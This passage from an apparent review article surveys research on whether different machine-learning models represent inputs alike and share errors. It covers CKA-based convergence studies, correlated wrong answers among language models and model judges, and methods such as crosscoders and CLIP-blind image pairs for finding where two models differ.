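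These results count against the view that models become more alike because they become more capable, at least within a single training run. They don't rule out convergence between larger models, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss gradual changes late in training. For the unusual pictures, a simpler explanation is that unfamiliar inputs lower both accuracy and alignment. Some alterations also remove information, such as colour and texture in a silhouette, so the fall in alignment in later layers can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. Each pair of networks shared a design, so the experiment can't show whether different designs would diverge in the same way.

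Changing the whole dataset is a broader but less controlled test. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) calculated linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. It then correlated the pairs' scores between datasets to check whether the pairs that scored higher on one also scored higher on another. For example, if three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on flowers and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on medical images, the correlation is 1, even though every score is 0.3 lower on the medical images.

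The correlation between collections averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the order of the pairs was largely stable even though the scores varied. Part of this stability could come from CKA's higher chance level for wide models, which would favour the same pairs on every collection. This probably isn't the main reason, because RSA gave similar results for which pairs were most alike.

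Ciernik and colleagues found that the order was less stable for aircraft and medical images, which look unlike the images in most of the other collections. It was most stable among models trained without labels or captions, and least stable between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. A high score on everyday photographs is therefore a reasonable guide to which models will be most alike on similar photographs. It is a poorer guide for medical images, and it doesn't predict how high the score will be on either.

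An informal replication posted online tested image classifiers on ImageNet-O, a collection designed to differ from ImageNet. The correlations between the models' alignment scores remained strong on ImageNet-O but were much weaker on random images. The post gives few details of the method, so it is only minor evidence. New test images also can't remove the effects of similar training. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models with more overlap in their training data or tasks often have more similar representations.

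### How much information the inputs share

In the experiment that showed closer alignment for more detailed captions, Huh and colleagues changed only the captions. They instructed a version of Llama 3 to shorten detailed descriptions of pictures to various lengths while keeping as much important visual information as possible.

They propose that shared information sets an upper limit on alignment. If a caption doesn't mention a car's colour, a language model can't reliably group it with other captions by that colour, however capable the model is. The experiment fits this idea, but longer captions differ from shorter ones in more than the information they contain. Each caption's vector is an average over its tokens, and an average over many tokens may depend less on a few unusual words. Researchers could check this by lengthening short captions without adding visual details.

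Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, studied the role of shared information more directly. They distinguished redundant information, which is present in both kinds of data, from unique information, which is present in only one. They used real datasets as well as controlled ones that varied the amounts of redundant and unique information. The highest alignment the models could reach depended on how much of the information was unique and on how different the two kinds of data were.

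Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that higher alignment was associated with better performance when the inputs shared much of their information, but this relationship did not hold when most of the information was unique to one input. For example, if only a speaker's tone of voice reveals sarcasm, a speech model that ignored tone might align better with a language model given the transcript than one that used tone, but it would be worse at detecting sarcasm. Low alignment between two models can therefore reflect useful information that only one of them receives. For the same reason, alignment between vision and language models could level off while both kinds of model continue to improve.

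## Whether models that represent inputs alike also answer and err alike

There is no mathematical reason to expect models to represent an input alike only when they understand it, so representational alignment can't be assumed to be a check on their answers. A two-layer linear network turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x, then into an output W₂W₁x. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical representations but different outputs. Two networks can also produce the same outputs from different representations, because the second layer can undo a stretch of the hidden vector that would change their CKA similarity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks of this kind and conclude that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. They also find that networks have less freedom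 to vary one without the other if they must keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed.

In trained models, similar representations seem to predict similar accuracy more reliably than the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that models with nearly identical representations almost always had similar accuracy, but that models with dissimilar representations often did too. Similar accuracy doesn't show that models make the same errors, however, since two models that are each right 80% of the time can fail on completely different inputs.

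### Higher alignment on problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared alignment on problems that models solve with alignment on problems they fail. They tested 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. The problems came in equal numbers from tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday common sense (HellaSwag). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

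The main analysis covers the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. Usama and Chang grouped the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them and computed the scores separately for each group.

| Problems | Number of problems | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 to 4 models correct) | 201 | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy (10 to 14 models correct) | 224 | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The gap in CKA was about the same with two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters (0.901 against 0.839). It was absent in early layers and largest near the end of the network. Usama and Chang conclude that alignment is highest where reasoning fails, which they consider the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts. However, the result concerns the level of alignment and doesn't show whether it rises as models become more capable.

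The difference in CKA between hard and easy problems also varied by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems by 0.122.

### Group size and the mix of problems

CKA's chance level rises as a set shrinks, and Usama and Chang didn't correct for chance. This matters little in the main comparison because the two groups are similar in size. If the representations vary mainly along 20 directions, the formula from Shi and colleagues gives a chance level of 0.100 for the hard group and 0.090 for the easy one. That difference of 0.010 is much smaller than the gap of 0.067. The chance levels for neighbour overlap differ by even less.

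A separate test on four models without instruction training is stronger evidence that group size isn't responsible. There the hard group was the larger one, with 173 problems against 100, so its chance level should have been lower. Its CKA was still much higher, at 0.962 against 0.827. (The paper gives this gap as 0.117, but the two figures differ by 0.135.)

The finer comparisons are less reliable. Usama and Chang got a U-shaped curve when they plotted CKA against the exact number of models that solved a problem, but chance alone would produce that shape, because chance CKA is higher for smaller groups of problems and the groups at the ends are small. No model solved 24 of the problems, exactly seven models solved each of another 90, and all 14 solved only five. With five effective directions, the chance level would be about 0.22 for the group of 24 and 0.06 for the group of 90. For the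 group of five, even unrelated models with wide layers can score close to 1, so the observed 0.912 is almost no evidence that the models are alike.

Group size could also explain why mathematics differs from the other subjects. Each subject has 200 problems, so the hard groups average only about 50, and the paper doesn't give their individual sizes. If few of the science problems were hard and few of the mathematics problems were easy, chance would raise CKA for hard science problems and easy mathematics problems, the groups that scored higher. Usama and Chang suggest instead that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. Drawing groups of equal size within each subject and calibrating the scores by shuffling would help decide between the two explanations.

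The hard and easy groups may also contain different proportions of each subject. The four gaps within subjects average only 0.02, less than a third of the gap for all problems together. A group that mixes two very different kinds of problem can have a high CKA because every model separates the two kinds. For example, if that separation accounts for half the variance in each model and the rest is spread evenly over nine unrelated directions, CKA is 0.90, even though the models' representations have nothing else in common. Much of the difference between 0.897 and 0.830 may therefore come from the mix of subjects in each group rather than the difficulty of the problems.

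Over all 800 problems, CKA between trained models was 0.612, well below its value in either group. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the analyses used different layers. Untrained models scored 0.864 on the same problems, which Usama and Chang take as evidence that training makes models' representations less alike. The result at least shows that raw CKA can be high before a model has learned anything.

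### Typical inputs and solvable problems

Saha and colleagues found higher agreement on typical, easily classified pictures and on predictable sentences. This seems to contradict the result for hard problems, but difficulty means different things in these studies. A TruthfulQA question can use simple, familiar words and still be hard to answer because it leads most models to repeat a popular myth. Models could represent such a question alike because of its ordinary wording, and fail it for an unrelated reason.

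The measures also differ. Saha and colleagues scored each input separately, whereas the CKA of the hard group describes only how the hard problems are arranged relative to one another, with no easy problems for comparison. In a collection of easy and hard problems, models' representations might agree less on where each hard problem belongs but still agree on the broad divisions among the hard problems.

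The choice of vectors may also matter. Saha and colleagues used pictures and six-word sentences, whereas the reasoning problems were much longer prompts, each represented by the vector of its last token. That vector may contain information about the answer the model is about to give as well as the question. Any of these differences could explain why the studies disagree. A direct test would score each of the 800 problems with fitted rotations and compare the scores with the number of models that solved it, separately for each subject.

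### Whether shared representations produce the answers

Usama and Chang also tested whether models that encode a problem similarly then process it similarly. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They called the layers before the probe first beat chance "pre-decision" and the later ones "post-decision". CKA averaged 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the post-decision layers, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce their answers differently.

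The drop is large, but how to interpret it depends on the dividing line. A probe can beat chance by detecting that a problem is about mathematics, long before the model has computed an answer. Late layers also prepare the next token, so the representations of two models that solve a problem in the same way might differ there if their answers begin with different words. Elsewhere, the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

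The next test applied the probe from one model to another model's activations. The probe was right 66% of the time about whether the second model succeeded, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so it carried over very little information about correctness. It may also have detected which problems are hard for all models.

Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. Only 1.5% did, but this test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of the answers changed, with rates from 3% to 7% across eight models. The paper doesn't compare this with removing an equal number of random directions, so it's unclear whether 5.5% is more than any small disturbance would cause.

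They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. Even if so, this doesn't show that the shared representations have little effect on the answers, because information that predicts whether an answer will be correct is different from the information a model uses to produce the answer. Removing the probe's directions leaves most of the shared structure in place, including the broad groupings that probably account for most of the CKA score. A more direct test would remove the directions two models share.

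Usama and Chang propose that models align more on hard problems because a hard problem makes a model spread its attention over more of the prompt, and this averaging makes different models' vectors more alike. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude. Prompt length could produce the same correlation, because Usama and Chang measured spread by entropy, which can be higher for longer prompts even when they aren't harder. The maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, or 3.9 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 5.3 for one of 200.

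For each pair of models, they also computed CKA separately for problems on which the two models gave the same answer and problems on which their answers differed. CKA averaged 0.906 for the same answer and 0.951 for different answers, and it was higher for different answers in 83 of the 91 pairs. High alignment on a group of problems therefore did not indicate that two models would answer them alike. The mix of subjects could explain this result too. Mathematics answers can be any number, so two wrong answers seldom match, and the problems with different answers probably include more mathematics.

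### Agreement expected from accuracy alone

Researchers can also study shared mistakes directly from models' answers, without looking inside the models. Raw agreement is misleading for this purpose, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, the expected share is

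$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=ab+(1-a)(1-b),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs of models that answer 1,000 questions.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
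| Questions both get right | 850 | 480 |
| Questions both get wrong | 50 | 280 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The strong pair agrees more often, but the weak pair has the higher corrected score.

The correction accounts for overall accuracy, but not for some questions being harder than others. Suppose both models in the strong pair always answer 800 easy questions correctly and have an independent 50% chance of getting each of 200 hard questions right. They will both be wrong on about 50 questions, and κ will again be 0.44, although neither model's success on a hard question predicts the other's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, shows algebraically that error consistency is a rescaled covariance between a model's successes and people's accuracy on each item. It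 describes the score as a measure of whether the model and people find the same items difficult.

Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA, which counts agreement only on the same option. It uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that split their probability between the same options don't count as disagreeing completely, even if their top choices differ. A simpler version uses only the chosen answers. With four options, the strong pair would choose the same answer on 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3% of questions by chance. If they chose the same wrong option on 30 of their 50 shared errors, CAPA would be 0.36. If they never chose the same wrong option, it would still be 0.20, because they fail on the same questions more often than expected by chance.

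### Shared wrong answers in 2025

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA, which measures how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict, to 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they conclude that difficulty isn't a significant cause of the trend.

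In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend with a different correction. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only the questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
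| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with people's. The models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated with one another, although a résumé has no single correct rating.

Kim and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of accuracy from those of a shared developer. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rate was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points and higher accuracy added 5. Models from different companies can also be closely related. A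 Google model and a Writer model on HELM gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The 33.3% figure for random choice assumes that models that err are equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If 75% of them pick one option and 12.5% pick each of the others, two models that choose independently will agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average of 60%. That average therefore shows that models tend to pick the same wrong options, but not that any two models agree more often than this shared tendency would predict.

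Errors in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models appear to share more of their mistakes. If the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions, strong models will tend to give the true answers to those questions, and the test will count these as shared mistakes. They would make up almost a third of the errors of a model with 90% accuracy, but at most 6% of the errors of a model with 50% accuracy. Wrong keys probably aren't the whole explanation, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between 15 models' errors on estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

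Models can also choose the same wrong option because they prefer certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotated the answer options and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors followed the option's letter rather than its content. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference is unlikely to explain agreement among strong models.

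### Newer models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models share wrong answers more often than tempting wrong options would explain. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and subtracted the agreement this would produce. Shared wrong answers remained more common than expected. The correction assumes that the two models fail on independent sets of questions, so some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for both.

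They also found that models whose ordinary writing is more alike tend to share more mistakes. They measured this similarity by compressing two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space. After they removed the effect of how often each character occurs, the corrected score for shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The compression measure uses only the models' output, so it doesn't show whether pairs that share more mistakes also have more similar representations.

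*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models as judges of which of two responses is better. On 400 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 2.6 of the 400 comparisons, while two of these models would both be wrong on about 20.

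Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40), but the correlation between these frontier models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adjusting for the difficulty of each comparison hardly changed the correlation between frontier models. But Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the open-weight models' errors, which are almost unrelated to the frontier models' errors, so this adjustment couldn't have removed much. About 20 wrong reference labels among the 400 would also be enough to produce the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation between open-weight judges, but those judges are wrong about 37% of the time, so a few wrong labels affect their correlation much less.

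The evidence on frontier models is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while several other models had correlations averaging 0.90. With so few tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions that both missed (71%, against an expected 38%). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be due to chance.

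### Faults that all the models share

Goel and colleagues cite an argument from vision research that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can be used to compare mechanisms when a model's internals can't be examined. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that similar representations might explain their results. This is plausible, but neither study compared the models' representations. Two models can repeat the same myth because it was common in their training text, even if they represent other inputs quite differently. A network's representations can also change without any change in its outputs, so even two models that make identical mistakes on every question may represent the questions differently. Testing the connection would require measuring representations and mistakes in the same models, then checking whether pairs with more similar representations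 share more mistakes after allowing for accuracy, question difficulty and tempting wrong options.

Comparing models also can't reveal a fault they all share. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. On 172 of the 3,000 items, all four gave the same answer, which contradicted a reference database. If each model had erred independently on 20% of the items, only about five such cases would be expected. The models' answers alone couldn't have distinguished these 172 items from those that all four got right.

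The same problem arises when researchers use consistent answers as a sign of reliability. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong, but 60% of all errors (1,213 of 2,014) came from answers consistent enough to pass a common filter. Similarly, if every model in a pool confuses two kinds of mushroom in the same way, their vectors for those mushrooms may agree closely, and a search for inputs with low representational alignment will then miss them.

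## Searching for inputs that two models represent differently

Comparing models can reveal a distinction that one model makes and another doesn't, though not a fault they all share. Input-level scores show which inputs a pool of models represents differently, but not what those inputs have in common or which model has the problem. Other methods search directly for groups of inputs, or for single features, on which two models differ.

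### Subtracting one similarity table from another

Some inputs form a tight cluster in one model but lie scattered in another. To find them, Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, start from each model's table of similarities between inputs, scaled so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. They subtract one table from the other and divide by the number of inputs, n:

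$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}\,(K_A-K_B).$$

An entry is positive if the two inputs are more similar in model A than in model B. The method then finds groups of inputs, instead of pairs, by calculating the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one per input, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A large positive eigenvalue indicates a group that model A clusters more strongly than model B, and the inputs with the largest weights are its clearest members. A large negative eigenvalue indicates a group that model B clusters more strongly.

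Suppose two models are given four pictures: a dog with the word "taxi" printed across it, a dog with "pizza", a ship with "taxi", and a ship with "pizza". Model A groups them by word, and model B groups them by object.

$$K_A-K_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1&0\\-1&0&0&1\\1&0&0&-1\\0&1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

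After division by 4, the eigenvalues are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 0.5, (1, −1, 1, −1), separates "taxi" from "pizza", and the eigenvector for −0.5, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates dogs from ships. Linear CKA between the two models is 0, which shows that they disagree but not that the disagreement concerns words and objects.

Jalali and colleagues ran a test of this kind on pictures from ten ImageNet classes with words laid over them. CLIP's most distinctive clusters grouped the pictures by the words, while DINOv2's grouped them by visual content. Earlier research had found that CLIP prioritizes text in a picture, so the method recovered a known difference. On a collection of dog pictures, DINOv2 mainly grouped the dogs by breed and CLIP by what they were doing.

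The paper also proves that the method works when the group is well separated from everything else in model A and only weakly clustered in model B. But the guarantee is useful only in very clean cases. For a group that makes up a tenth of the collection, the average similarity within the group in model B must be about 0.01 or less for the theorem to guarantee that at least three quarters of the eigenvector's squared weight is inside the group. Most of the evidence that the method works therefore comes from experiments.

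In one check on animal faces, the researchers took the centre of a cluster's top four pictures and measured how close it was to four more pictures from the cluster and four random ones. In DINOv2, where the method had found the cluster, all the cluster's pictures were closer to the centre than the random ones. In CLIP, some random pictures were closer than pictures from the cluster. This confirms that the cluster exists in DINOv2's vectors and not in CLIP's, but it doesn't show that the pictures share a single property that a person would recognise.

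### Comparing ranks

Two models' similarities may not be on the same scale, so Jalali and colleagues adjust the scales until the largest eigenvalues of the two tables nearly match. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, replace distances with ranks instead. Their method, RDX, has four steps:

1. For each input, rank all the others by distance, separately in each model.
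2. For each pair of inputs, subtract the rank in model B from the rank in model A, divide by the smaller of the two, and squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1.
3. Cluster the inputs so that those much closer in model A than in model B fall together. Discard the cluster with the weakest differences.
4. From each remaining cluster, show a person a small grid of pictures, usually 9 to 25. The grid is the explanation.

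Swapping the models gives the groups that are distinctive of model B. In symbols, the second step is

$$G_{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^A_{ij}-r^B_{ij}}{\min(r^A_{ij},\,r^B_{ij})}\right),$$

where r is a rank and γ sets how quickly the score reaches its limits. The division gives more weight to close neighbours. With γ = 1, a pair ranked 2nd in model A and 40th in model B scores −1.00, while a pair ranked 400th and 438th scores only −0.09, although both ranks differ by 38.

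Kondapaneni and colleagues checked the method on models with known differences. They trained two networks on handwritten digits, some flipped vertically. One network learned the same label for a digit and its flipped version, and the other learned separate labels. The grids showed that the first network mixed normal and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s. In another test, they used a model that scores each bird picture on 112 concepts, and deleted the score for "spotted wing". The grids for the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots, while those for the full version showed mostly spotted birds.

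Older methods explain each model separately and leave the comparison to the reader. In these tests, these methods often produced nearly identical grids for both models because they show the strongest examples of each concept, on which the models mostly agree. In the digit comparisons, at most two of their six grids concerned the known difference.

RDX also did better on a numerical score, the share of picture pairs in a grid that are closer in one model than in the other. This is weaker evidence, because RDX chooses its pictures by nearly the same criterion. According to the paper, two methods with equal scores can also show quite different things. The tests with known differences are more convincing, although the researchers judged by eye whether the grids matched, and most of the planted differences were simple.

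### One dictionary of features for two models

Both methods so far return groups of inputs. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead return features, which are directions in a model's activations that ideally each correspond to one concept. A crosscoder is a small network trained on the activations of two models reading the same text. For each piece of text, it reconstructs both models' activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has one strength, which both models share, but a separate vector for each model. If a feature's vector has substantial length for one model and almost none for the other, researchers flag the feature as exclusive to the first model.

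Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested these flags on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B: the base model, and the chat model made from it by further training. They measured a feature's exclusivity by

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

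where the two d's are the feature's vectors. A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5, and one with lengths of 1 and 0.05 scores 0.975. Scores above 0.9 count as "chat-only". The standard crosscoder gave 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

The false positives come from a training penalty that encourages the crosscoder to use few features. The penalty grows with the length of every active vector, and it can shrink a weak one to zero. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's. Let the training loss be the squared length of whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, plus 0.5 for each unit of vector length it uses. Including the base model's vector would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only 0.2² = 0.04. The crosscoder therefore leaves it out,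 and the feature looks chat-only even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. The penalty is the same for one shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model as for two separate features with one vector of length 1 each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

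To catch both errors, they calculated what multiple of each supposedly chat-only vector best explained the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best explained the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature, and near 1 if both models have it equally. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length. This rule doesn't penalise keeping a weak vector, and it discourages splitting a concept in two because the two features would take up more of the limit than one. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found were genuine, including one for requests for harmful instructions and one for false statements by the user.

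These features also affected the chat model's output. The researchers added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from its normal ones. Over the first few words of a response, the half of the features with the highest exclusivity scores closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, exclusivity scores did not identify the more important half.

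### Comparing models with different designs

A base model and its chat version have the same design and probably share most of their features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use the method on models with different designs, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers first matched up stretches of text, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

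Jiralerspong and Bricken also changed the crosscoder so that part of its dictionary can reconstruct only Llama's activations, another part only Qwen's, and the rest both. In artificial data with known exclusive concepts, this version found more of those concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. Some false positives seem unavoidable with this design, because the features reserved for each model will learn something even if the models hardly differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a missed difference may matter more than a false alarm in a safety check.

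Qwen's exclusive features included one for Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. The researchers tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's vector in the activations while the model writes. Across 30 prompts, adding the Qwen feature moved Qwen's answers towards the party's narratives and subtracting it moved them away, but the same feature had almost no effect in Llama.

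Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences. But when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found that one of the features exclusive to GPT-OSS controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright.

Most of the exclusive features had no such effect on behaviour. In three training runs with different random starts, the crosscoder found the party feature every time but the American exceptionalism feature only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to produce candidates, which other tests must then confirm.

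### From near-identical pictures to wrong answers

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, linked a gap in models' representations to mistakes the models make. Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP to encode the pictures. If CLIP gives two visibly different pictures almost the same vector, the language model may be unable to tell them apart.

The researchers looked for such pictures in ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They then identified visible differences within the pairs and wrote simple two-choice questions about them, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting test, the Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model scores a point only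 if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair.

| Who answered | Pairs with both answers correct |
|---|---|
| People (four volunteers) | 91% to 96% |
| GPT-4V | 38.7% |
| Independent random guesses | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% |
| LLaVA | 6.0% |

The paper reports that people answered 95.7% of single questions correctly. The table gives the range this implies for pairs, because the exact figure depends on whether their mistakes fell in the same pairs or in different ones.

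LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, scored far below random guessing, as one would expect if it couldn't distinguish the two pictures in a pair. The correct answers for the two pictures are normally opposite, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets only one right and scores nothing, while random guesses are sometimes both right. GPT-4V's score hardly changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers (40.3%) or relabelled them (37.3%), so the format of the questions doesn't explain its mistakes.

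Tong and colleagues then tested CLIP without a language model. They had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and prepared 15 pairs of pictures for each pattern, with a short description of each picture. A model had to match both pictures in a pair to their descriptions. Ten CLIP-type models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state (such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind).

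LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation of 0.87. For InstructBLIP, another open model that uses CLIP, the correlation was 0.71. Tong and colleagues conclude that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it. But each correlation is based on only nine patterns, so the true value for InstructBLIP could be from about 0.1 to 0.9. Google's Bard and Gemini also had correlations with CLIP, of 0.79 and 0.72. They may depend on something like CLIP, or some tasks, such as counting, may just be harder for any vision model than others, such as naming a colour.

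A better test is to change what the language model receives. Replacing three quarters of CLIP's signal in LLaVA with DINOv2's raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but made it worse at following instructions. Feeding in both signals side by side raised the score to 16.7% without that loss. This also doubled the number of visual tokens, but giving LLaVA even more tokens from CLIP alone, by using larger images, raised the score only to 6.0%. LLaVA's low score was therefore at least partly due to visual information missing from CLIP's signal.

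It probably wasn't the whole cause, because 18.7% is still very low. In LLaVA-1.5, adding DINOv2 raised the score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150, and adding a different vision model, MAE, gave almost the same gain. Changing CLIP itself also had a modest effect. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of CLIP to arrange pictures more like DINOv2 (*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*). These versions scored 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points higher on the matching test, or three or four more pairs out of 135.

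### Later results on the same pictures

GPT-4V's score of 38.7% dates from autumn 2023 and is a poor guide to how current multimodal models would do. Researchers still use the 300 questions, for example in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026). Results on other questions suggest that models have improved a lot since 2023. In three categories of *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a newer test of multimodal models' weaknesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%.

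CLIP-type models have improved less on the matching test. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports average scores of about 15% to 16% for two further-trained versions of a smaller CLIP model, and 19% to 24% for two versions of the larger model that Tong and colleagues used to choose the pairs. Other training methods reached higher scores with the larger model. Each pattern has 15 pairs, so a single pair changes its score by 6.67 points, and only the overall averages are informative.

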